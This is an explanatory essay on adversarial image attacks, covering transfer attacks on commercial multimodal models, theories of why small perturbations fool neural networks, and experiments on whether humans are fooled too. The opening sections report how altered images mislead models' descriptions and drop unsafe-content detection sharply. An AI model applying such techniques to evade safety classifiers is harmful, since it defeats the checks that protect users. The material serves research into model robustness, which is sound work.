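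The test paired each of 1,000 photographs with a target, a photograph of something quite different. In one pair, the original showed a butterfly and the target showed a man asleep in bed with cats. The commercial model described both the altered original and the target, and an AI judge rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5, which under the judge's instructions meant that both descriptions had the same main subject. Given the altered butterfly photograph, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all described someone in bed surrounded by cats.

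On average, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time. It succeeded 77.2% of the time against GPT-5.4, 81.6% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% against Gemini 3.1. Even against MiMo V2.5, the most resistant of the ten models, it succeeded 62.3% of the time. The weakest older attack in the same comparison succeeded only 0.6% of the time, so lenient judging can't explain these results.

Some descriptions that the judge counted as successes still included details from the original picture. When the original was a motorboat and the target was sheep in a field, several models described sheep in the back of a red vehicle, and some mentioned the boat's Yamaha logo. A few called the picture surreal or digitally edited. Someone reading those descriptions might well suspect that something was wrong.

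The attack also reduced six of the commercial models' average accuracy on specific questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%. In another test, models had to decide whether pictures contained violence or other unsafe material. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

All these figures depend on a generous limit on how much the image can be changed. Nie and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, which is twice the standard limit for CIFAR-10 and four times the standard for ImageNet. Whether people overlook changes of that size would need to be tested separately. On the six models that they also attacked with smaller changes, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, the attack still fooled GPT-5.4 52% of the time.

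Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found that reasoning before answering gave no consistent protection. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. The six-point rise is only weak evidence that reasoning makes matters worse, but the result does count against relying on it as a defence. Reasoning did reduce mistakes on altered arithmetic problems and examination questions. In the arithmetic problems, however, the model could reread an accurate text. Here the attack has already changed the numbers that represent the picture inside the model, so further reasoning may only build on the false reading.

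Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, reached a similar result with a different attack. They had no access to the commercial models beforehand, but the attack succeeded 64% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60% when the model used extended reasoning. Each test used only 100 pairs of pictures, so that difference could easily be chance.

Their headline figure of 97% for GPT-5 is higher than the 77.2% for GPT-5.4, but the two are not comparable. They counted any similarity rating of at least 0.3 as a success, and the version of the attack that reached 97% sent the model 121 questions about each picture while preparing it. Their most useful contribution may be a check on the AI judge, in which people rated 300 of the results and agreed with it 93.7% of the time.

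Newer models have done somewhat better, though not in every family. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a third attack on six commercial models and then, in August 2026, on five more recent ones. Both rounds used the same 1,000 pairs of pictures, a budget of 16/255 and a pass mark of 0.5.

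| Family | Earlier model | Attack success | Later model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 55.7–61.4% |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini Flash | 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The average for the five later models was 66.7%. The altered pictures also remained fairly effective after ordinary handling. In a smaller test on the six earlier models, saving the pictures as compressed JPEG files, as many websites do, lowered the success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

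A low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong model, so a better attack on the same model may succeed far more often. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three versions, the best older attack that Jia and colleagues tried succeeded 25.0% of the time, while their own succeeded 55.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues found a similar increase on GPT-5.4, where an attack published in 2025 had succeeded only 29.1% of the time.

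None of these three studies tested GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. A sudden fix seems unlikely because the later models in the table are so close to those releases. But two model families improved and one got slightly worse, so the results can't reliably predict the success rate for the new models.

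## Why do these perturbations exist?

Researchers have well-established methods for finding adversarial examples but still disagree about why these examples exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that more than a decade of work has produced many theories but no consensus. The answer affects what we should expect of future models. Attacks should get harder as training improves if they exploit accidental flaws, but if they exploit something that also makes models accurate, preventing them may reduce accuracy.

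### Networks that behave like weighted sums

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the oldest of the main explanations in 2014. They argued that a network responds to small changes much as a weighted sum would, so thousands of tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Until then, many researchers had suspected instead that deep networks were so irregular that wrong answers lay in tiny pockets around every picture.

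If errors lay in pockets, an opponent would have to hit an exact spot, and a slightly larger change would overshoot it, whereas if the network is nearly linear, the direction of the change matters much more than its exact size. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a picture of a handwritten 4 by increasing amounts in the gradient-sign direction and recorded the network's score for each digit. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of sizes. Such broad regions of error also make it less surprising that a change designed to fool one network can fool another.

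If this explanation is right, a model very unlike a weighted sum should also react differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares an input with a stored pattern and loses confidence as the input moves away from it in any direction. It got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Ordinary networks had given their wrong answers with almost complete confidence. However, RBF networks handle normal variation badly, and deeper versions that could resist attack were hard to train. Designers favour nearly linear parts because they are easy to train, but on this account their near-linearity also makes networks easy to fool.

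*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the starting assumption of the linear explanation. Many networks are exact weighted sums within small regions of the input space, with different weights in each region. The study found that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the region changes more often along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. It concluded that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption". That seems too strong, because a line made of many short pieces can still be almost straight, and counting the pieces doesn't show how sharply it bends. Better evidence against a purely linear account is that many small steps fool networks more reliably than one long step, a point that Salvatore and colleagues also make.

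Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raise a different objection, that linearity isn't enough to make a classifier fragile. They blame the angle of the boundary between categories. Suppose that cats score −1 and dogs +1 on one measurement of a picture, while a second measurement is almost 0 for both. One classifier uses only the first measurement. Another adds ten times the second measurement to the first. Both are weighted sums and give the same answers on ordinary pictures. But an opponent has to change a measurement by about 1 to fool the first classifier and by only about 0.1 to fool the second.

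These objections count against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linearity is the primary cause of the weakness. They don't rule out the more modest claim that linearity accounts for many of the mistakes that different models share. Linearity explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why training produces the second kind of classifier when the first would suffice.

### Useful cues that people can't see

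Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks have these fragile weights because they help predict the right label. In their view, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, even in new photographs. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, so networks learn these patterns along with ears and tails.

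They define a feature as any number f(x) calculated from a picture x. With two categories, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] > 0,

which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an opponent has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A fragile feature helps classify ordinary images but can mislead once an opponent alters them slightly. For example, a texture might average +0.02 in cats and −0.02 in dogs. If the opponent can shift it by 0.05, an average cat's texture becomes −0.03 and counts as evidence for "dog". The same shift would lower a feature that averages +1 in cats only to +0.95, which would still be evidence for "cat".

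To test whether such features exist, the team trained an ordinary classifier and picked a new label for each training picture. They altered each picture slightly until the classifier gave it the new label, then saved the altered picture with that label. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

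They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. Under the rule, for instance, every cat becomes a "deer" and every deer becomes a "dog". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | A reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
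| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more striking result because, under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to a wrong answer. A network that had learned from visible shapes would label an ordinary deer "dog" and score close to zero. A network that answers "deer" correctly must have relied on whatever the attack added to the cat pictures.

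In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. They used a network trained on inputs altered to fool it, a method called adversarial training. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until this network's last internal layer gave nearly the same numbers for both. The adjusted pictures should contain mainly the features that a resistant network uses. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way had good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network for the adjustments instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both classifiers were trained the same way, so the data must play a part in the weakness.

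The explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs should pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed-rule labels. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

### Challenges to the wrong-label experiment

Several researchers soon reran or varied this experiment. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the altered pictures might contain faint traces of visible features. An attack that pushes a cat towards "dog" could make it look slightly more like a dog, and when labels are random, even a trace is informative. Goh trained a simple classifier on the random-label pictures using only ten features that were provably hard to alter. It got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, so such traces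 probably explain some of the 63.3%. The same method scored 6.81% when trained on the fixed-rule pictures, which is worse than guessing, so traces are less likely to explain the 43.7%.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that wrong labels can teach a network even when nobody alters the pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and had it label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace argues that the mistakes carry information about the network that made them, so the second network partly copies the first.

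In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to their critics. They accept that one network copies another, but say that it copies features. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A second network trained on that label then learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true. If the first network's mistakes came from meaningless quirks, copying them would not help the second network classify new photographs.

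In the same discussion, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presented attacks that seem to exploit such quirks. The method searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still answer correctly. Within the standard limit of 8/255, these changes fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

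Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of attack. A network trained on his non-transferring examples got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. It had learned the visible shapes with their wrong labels. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples got 23.7% right, well above guessing but well below the original 43.7%, so the size of the effect depends on the method of attack.

He also built a task in which the data contain no fragile features. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can separate the two kinds even if an opponent moves every pixel by 0.9. Yet a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the examples, wrong labels included, changed its answer on almost every test picture when the pixels were moved by 0.01. The cause here was overfitting. The network bent its boundary around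 individual mislabelled pictures, and stopping the training early avoided the problem.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that fixing flaws in models won't be enough while useful but fragile features remain, not that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful, which fits their account of transfer. Both sides can be right, since a single network can be open to both kinds of attack. The difference matters in practice because an attacker who can't see a model's weights needs changes that transfer. The successful attacks on commercial models in 2026 therefore probably relied on features that many models share.

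Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the fragile features are. They made sets of pictures with mainly robust or mainly fragile features and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the networks learned without labels to match different versions of a picture, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. The researchers then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, as a share of its accuracy when the network had trained on normal pictures.

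On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of normal accuracy under every method, while fragile features fell to 30.7% under the worst one. On a harder set of small photographs, the lowest figures were 67.2% for robust features and 13.4% for fragile ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that the companion experiment's "robust" pictures gave little protection under other training methods or stronger attacks.

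This is good evidence that fragile features are less general than ears and tails. The fixed-rule result still holds, because networks trained with labels use these features, which help them with new photographs. But the evidence makes it more plausible that a different training method could avoid some of these features without losing much accuracy.

### Too many directions to defend

Other explanations are based on the number of values in a picture. Because an attacker can alter thousands of them, there may always be a small change that produces a wrong answer, whatever the network has learned.

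In such spaces, most pictures are far from one another but very close to the edge of their category. Two random CIFAR-sized pictures, with each of their 3,072 values between 0 and 1, typically lie about 22.6 apart in straight-line distance. If a flat boundary through the middle divides all possible pictures into two categories, a random picture typically lies only about 0.29 from that boundary. If the boundary gives every value equal weight, an opponent can cover that distance by changing each value by about 1.3 colour steps out of 255.

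Other versions of the argument start from a classifier's ordinary mistakes. Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 random numbers from a bell curve with a spread of 1. If a classifier gets just 1% of inputs wrong, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees that at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of a mistake, however the mistakes are arranged. That distance is about 4% of a typical input's length, which is about 55.

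These calculations rely on distances that are typical for random noise, which may not apply to photographs because they are nothing like noise and fill only a tiny part of the space. The number of pixels also can't explain why some networks resist attack far better than others on pictures of the same size.

A theorem from February 2026 avoids the objection about noise because it holds for any fixed picture. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks, a standard design for images that applies the same small set of weights at every position. They show that if a network gives one of two answers, a single gradient step of fixed length changes its answer with a probability of at least 95%. The length of a picture, treated as a list of numbers, grows with the square root of how many numbers it has, so the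 fixed step is a smaller fraction of that length in larger pictures. They also show that a step of this size is essentially the smallest change that could work.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The weights are random, as they are before training begins.
- The number of layers stays fixed as pictures get larger.
- No layer is much wider than the one before it, and none is too narrow for the size of the picture.
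- Each unit responds smoothly to its input. This leaves out the ReLU, a very common unit with a sharp corner, but allows smooth versions of it.

For a random network, the output is probably no larger than some constant a, and the slope at the picture is probably at least some constant C. The slope also changes by no more than a third of C within a distance of 2a/C. If a and C are both 1, the opponent can move a distance of 2 while the slope stays at two-thirds or more, so the output falls by at least 4/3. Since the output started no higher than 1, it ends below zero and the answer flips.

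Much of the proof is devoted to showing that the slope hardly changes, which is a precise form of Goodfellow's near-linearity. The linear and geometric explanations therefore largely coincide for random networks. The theorem also shows that a network can be fragile before it has learned any features from data. But "most" in the paper's title means most settings of random weights, and the networks people use have been trained. An untrained network's answers are meaningless, and the theorem doesn't rule out that training reduces or removes the fragility.

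### Categories that take in too much

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed early on that networks also give confident answers when shown random noise. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, and for 93.4% of the noise images it assigned some category a probability above 50%. Its average confidence in these cases was 84.4%.

Salvatore and colleagues build their explanation on a similar observation. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all possible inputs to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of the available space, every picture of a dog or an aeroplane is close to some member of that set, so a small change is enough to make the network label it "cat".

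Nobody can list all the members of such a set, so they sampled it. They started with a picture of random noise and used the gradient to change its pixels, a little at a time, to make the network more confident of "cat". They stopped when confidence passed 90%, then repeated the process from new noise. For an ordinary network, the finished samples still look like noise to a person.

They then measured how many independent directions the samples varied in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the amount of variation λ in each direction:

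dimension = (sum of the λs)² ÷ (sum of the squared λs).

If samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in any others, the result is 3² ÷ 3 = 3. If the variation is 8 in one direction and 1 in each of two others, the result is 100 ÷ 66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

For a network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no resistance to attack, the sets had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of one category had about 10 by the same measure, and about 20 by a second method based on the distances between neighbouring samples. On ImageNet, the network's sets had over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while photographs had about 20. CLIP, which learns from captions rather than fixed labels, gave similar results. Its set for a string of meaningless letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

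Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to show why dimension should matter. They represent a category as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in the space of all CIFAR-sized pictures. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds one-sixth to its expected squared distance from a random picture. This squared distance is about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions and about 50 for those with all 3,072.

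If the explanation is right, networks that resist attack better should have categories with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that varied widely in robust accuracy. The more robust networks' categories did have fewer dimensions, and random pictures lay further from them. But the most robust networks' categories still had about 250 dimensions, far more than photographs have. A few samples from these networks, drawn from the categories with the fewest dimensions, were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

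The correlation supports the theory, because it could have turned out otherwise and nobody had trained these networks to have smaller categories. But it doesn't show that large categories cause the weakness. Adversarial training, the dominant defence, may both shrink the categories and make networks resistant, without one effect causing the other. The sampling method also links the two measurements. Every search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a "cat" input lies close to every starting point, the search stops early and the samples stay almost as scattered as the noise. A short distance could therefore produce a high measured dimension, rather than the reverse.

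One network in the study is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the theory. It withstood attack on 43% of test pictures, but its categories still had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions. A category can apparently extend in almost every direction and still be farther from many real photographs than the attack is allowed to move them. A more direct test would be to shrink the categories without adversarial training and see whether resistance improves. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network to reject random noise completely, but a single gradient step applied to the noise fooled it again. Removing the obvious members of an oversized category evidently leaves others nearby.

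### Features that share neurons

The remaining explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A network may need to represent many more features than it has neurons, the units that make up its layers. It can do so if only a few features are present in any one picture. Each feature then corresponds to a pattern of activity across several neurons, and the patterns partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Because the patterns overlap, each feature slightly activates others, which is called interference.

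Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attacks exploit this interference. Suppose the feature for cat ears overlaps with 50 others, and each adds a tenth of its strength to the cat-ears signal. An ordinary picture might contain two of the 50 at full strength, which adds 0.2. The network can learn to ignore anything below 0.3. An attacker who raises all 50 features by just 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network detects ears that aren't there. The change looks like noise because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with cat ears.

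Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present, because rarer features lead to more sharing. Networks with more sharing were generally easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment. When they used adversarial training to make the networks more resistant, sharing decreased. In the networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

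The pattern had two exceptions. Vulnerability dropped for a while when features formed opposite pairs, with one feature using the positive side of a direction and another the negative side. The adversarially trained networks were often more resistant than expected from their level of sharing. So vulnerability seems to depend on how features overlap as well as how much.

The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody knows the true list of features in a real image classifier. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate programs designed to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of features at a time. These programs rebuilt the activity better for networks with more adversarial training, which suggests less sharing. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a standard image network from 126 to 351.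 The single-step attack barely changed that number, although it increased activity in the earliest layer. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues for the link, using toy models and public datasets.

Researchers can't yet change the amount of sharing in a real network and watch what happens to attacks, which is the main gap in the evidence. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and claim only that superposition is at least one cause. Their autoencoder result could also arise because a resistant network has stopped using fragile features, leaving fewer features to rebuild.

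### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they describe different parts of the same process. A network might learn a faint texture that helps identify cats and store it in a pattern that overlaps with others. If the network responds almost linearly, an attacker can strengthen that texture with many tiny changes. The "cat" category then includes many inputs that look nothing like cats, and every photograph of a dog is close to some of them.

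Researchers disagree about which cause matters most. Neither training data nor high dimension can be the whole cause, because random networks are fragile before they see any data, and networks that take pictures of the same size differ greatly in how well they resist attack. If a network classified full-sized photographs as accurately under attack as it did ordinarily, that would refute the claim that high dimension makes the weakness inevitable, although the theorem about random networks would still hold.

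Fragile features and interference are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Both predict that attacks will look like noise, and both can account for the wrong-label experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the new network learned something useful from the altered pictures because the attack had activated overlapping combinations of useful features. To test the two explanations, researchers would have to reduce the overlap inside a real image classifier while keeping the same photographs and using no adversarial training. Most attacks should then fail if interference is the main cause, but they should work about as well as before if the main cause is fragile features in the photographs. In that second case, a new network trained on the altered pictures should also still learn to recognise ordinary ones.

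## Are people really not fooled?

Adversarial examples are surprising mainly because people supposedly still judge them correctly. For several years this was largely an assumption, based on researchers looking at their own altered images. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noted that nobody had tested it thoroughly, and set out to do so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

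Any such test puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because nobody can calculate a gradient for a brain. Researchers have to design the pictures to fool networks and hope that they also fool people. The fair comparison is therefore with attacks that transfer between networks, not with attacks that use the target's own weights.

### A glimpse of an altered picture

Elsayed and colleagues tried to make transfer as likely as possible. They attacked ten networks at once and gave each an extra first layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. They allowed changes of up to 32 colour steps, twice the limit in the attacks on commercial models and enough for people to notice on the screen.

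Thirty-eight people then sorted photographs as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flickering patterns that cut short further processing. For comparison, people also saw photographs with the same kind of change added upside down. Flipping the change kept its size and texture but broke its match with the photograph. The flipped changes altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

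People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up than when it was upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. Counting each person once for each pair of categories, accuracy fell in only 61 of 91 cases.

The changes steered people towards a particular wrong answer as well as making the pictures harder to recognise. In another condition, both available answers were wrong. A person might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the category the researchers had altered the picture towards more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, although the effect was clear only in their faster answers.

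With more time, people were mostly not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues report that their typical pictures did not fool people who had unlimited time. In a later test with cats and dogs and no time limit, 50 people still had an error rate of 13.5% when the change was the right way up and 8.9% when it was upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that changes this large may have covered up parts of the animal that people needed to see.

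Time might help for either of two reasons. The brain has many feedback connections that the attacked networks lacked, and these may correct a first impression. Or people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to different changes, which an attack on a network without feedback would not find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Choosing between two altered pictures

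Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 colour steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. For example, a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" in one copy and "truck" in the other. Sometimes people had to choose the copy that looked more like a cat, and sometimes the one that looked more like a truck. Their answers for the same pair differed depending on the question, so they can't just have been picking the more distorted copy.

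When the changes were only two steps, people chose the copy that the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so many participants, this difference was very unlikely to be chance. A neural network that had played no part in making the pictures chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time at the same size of change. Over all four sizes of change, people were between 5 and 7 percentage points above chance.

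These people did not mistake an omelette for a cat. When participants had to name single pictures, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. Comparing two copies is a far more sensitive test because what the copies share doesn't affect the choice, so even a faint difference can decide it.

Suppose the evidence for "omelette" in a photograph exceeds the evidence for "cat" by 10 units, and a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies by about 1 unit from one look to the next. If an attacker adds 0.07 units of "cat" to one of two copies, a person asked which looks more like a cat will pick that copy about 52% of the time. To make the person call the omelette a cat, the attacker would have to add about 10 units, over 140 times as much.

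A small shift could still matter to someone who wants to influence millions of choices. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility of altering a photograph of a politician to make them look more trustworthy, but they tested only categories of objects and animals.

### Guessing what the machine saw

People might also be able to tell what a machine will mistake a picture for, even if they would not make the mistake themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people, who had no time limit. Most participants had to guess which label a machine had given a strange picture. Some pictures were altered photographs or digits, but many were abstract patterns that a program had generated from scratch and adjusted until a network confidently labelled them as something like "bagel".

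Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance, even with 48 labels to choose from. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure measures how many people beat chance, not how often they agreed with the machine. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, anyone who matched the machine twice counted as agreeing with it, and so would about 45% of people choosing labels blindfolded. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement.

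| What people saw and chose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Eight pictures resembling television static | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 73% | 50% |
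| Objects with an altered surface | 60% | 50% |

All of these results are above chance, but several are low, and they depend heavily on which wrong answers people could choose from. One pattern that a network labelled "volcano" contains a glowing orange curve. People can easily pick "volcano" over a random label, but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. On ten patterns with such competing labels, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had been more than 99% confident with a thousand labels available. Dujmović and colleagues also generated their own static-like pictures, and people did no better than guessing on them.

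People can often see a resemblance once someone suggests it, but they seldom see enough to identify the machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and the same is true of the cat-like omelette. A classifier has to choose a label and can't express this difference.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known altered panda. They suggested that this might be because the eye or the screen doesn't register such tiny changes, rather than because of how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also make mistakes after changes that people see clearly but ignore, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

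### Pictures made against robust networks

All the altered photographs described so far came from attacks on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) also attacked adversarially trained networks, and the photographs from those attacks had a far larger effect on people.

Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, bird and crab. The researchers limited the total change to each picture, measured as the straight-line distance from the original, to 30. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and the two most different pictures possible are 388 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly over the picture would move every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, though the attack could also concentrate the change where it had the most effect.

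When pictures were altered to fool a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the attacker aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The size of the changes alone can't explain this, because changes of the same size made to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, did not work either.

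This fits the distinction Ilyas and colleagues drew between robust and fragile features. A robust network relies less on fragile features, so an attacker has to change more substantial ones, which people are more likely to use too.

It is debatable whether these people were fooled. If most viewers see a crab, the picture may now contain enough of a crab for "crab" to be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues took the label of the original photograph as correct, but had already noted that fooling people who have unlimited time would require a better standard than people's own labels. Gaziv and colleagues found similar effects for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, but didn't test people who could study a picture at leisure.

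People were still harder to mislead than the machines. The attacker needed a change about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as a second robust network's.

### Where people and robust networks disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks, which can steer people's answers so well, also sort pictures in much the same way as people. To expose any difference, they took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create pictures that two of them confidently placed in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". These were new pictures rather than slightly altered photographs, so there was no limit on the size of the change.

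Sixty people judged the resulting 1,008 pictures, with no time limit. Each picture went to ten people, who chose between the two classifiers' labels. Reznik and colleagues then checked how well the classifiers predicted each person's choice.

| Source of the prediction | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on pictures made to set them against each other | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures made using other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
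| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other people who saw the picture | 85.0–86.8% |

The first row needs careful interpretation because the researchers chose pictures to which two of the four classifiers gave opposite answers. Each person's choice therefore matched one classifier and not the other, so the average for the four had to be about 50%. But any one classifier could have scored much higher if the others scored lower. In a simulation where one classifier's categories matched people's, that classifier predicted between 85.5% and 87.9% of choices. None of the real classifiers did better than the others, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

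The 17 other classifiers give a fairer measure of the general gap between classifiers and people, because nobody had designed the pictures to fool them. They agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were ones that similar classifiers had already disagreed on. Among the 17, the classifiers that withstood attacks better did not agree with people noticeably more often.

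Reznik and colleagues also point out that people had an advantage, because the search targeted particular classifiers and no one can yet target a particular person in the same way. Individual people may have odd blind spots that no experiment has found.

People and networks can also disagree in the opposite way, when a picture changes greatly but the network's answer stays the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, obvious changes to photographs while keeping one network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, that network still labelled every picture correctly with almost complete confidence, although many had become coloured noise. A second network, used in place of a human viewer, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures. Only five people took part in the human test, so it is uncertain how much people and the network differ, but we would expect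 such pictures if a network's categories include far more images than people would accept.

### Visual illusions

A common objection is that people are easy to fool too, sometimes in ways that machines are not. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equally long lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

One motion illusion fools people but not the neural networks tested on it. The Russian news report *Мозг обмануть легко, но ИИ не поддался* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which people watched something move in one direction and then judged the position of a still object, which seemed to have shifted. Neural networks given the same sequence, including some built for video, placed the object almost exactly where they had before.

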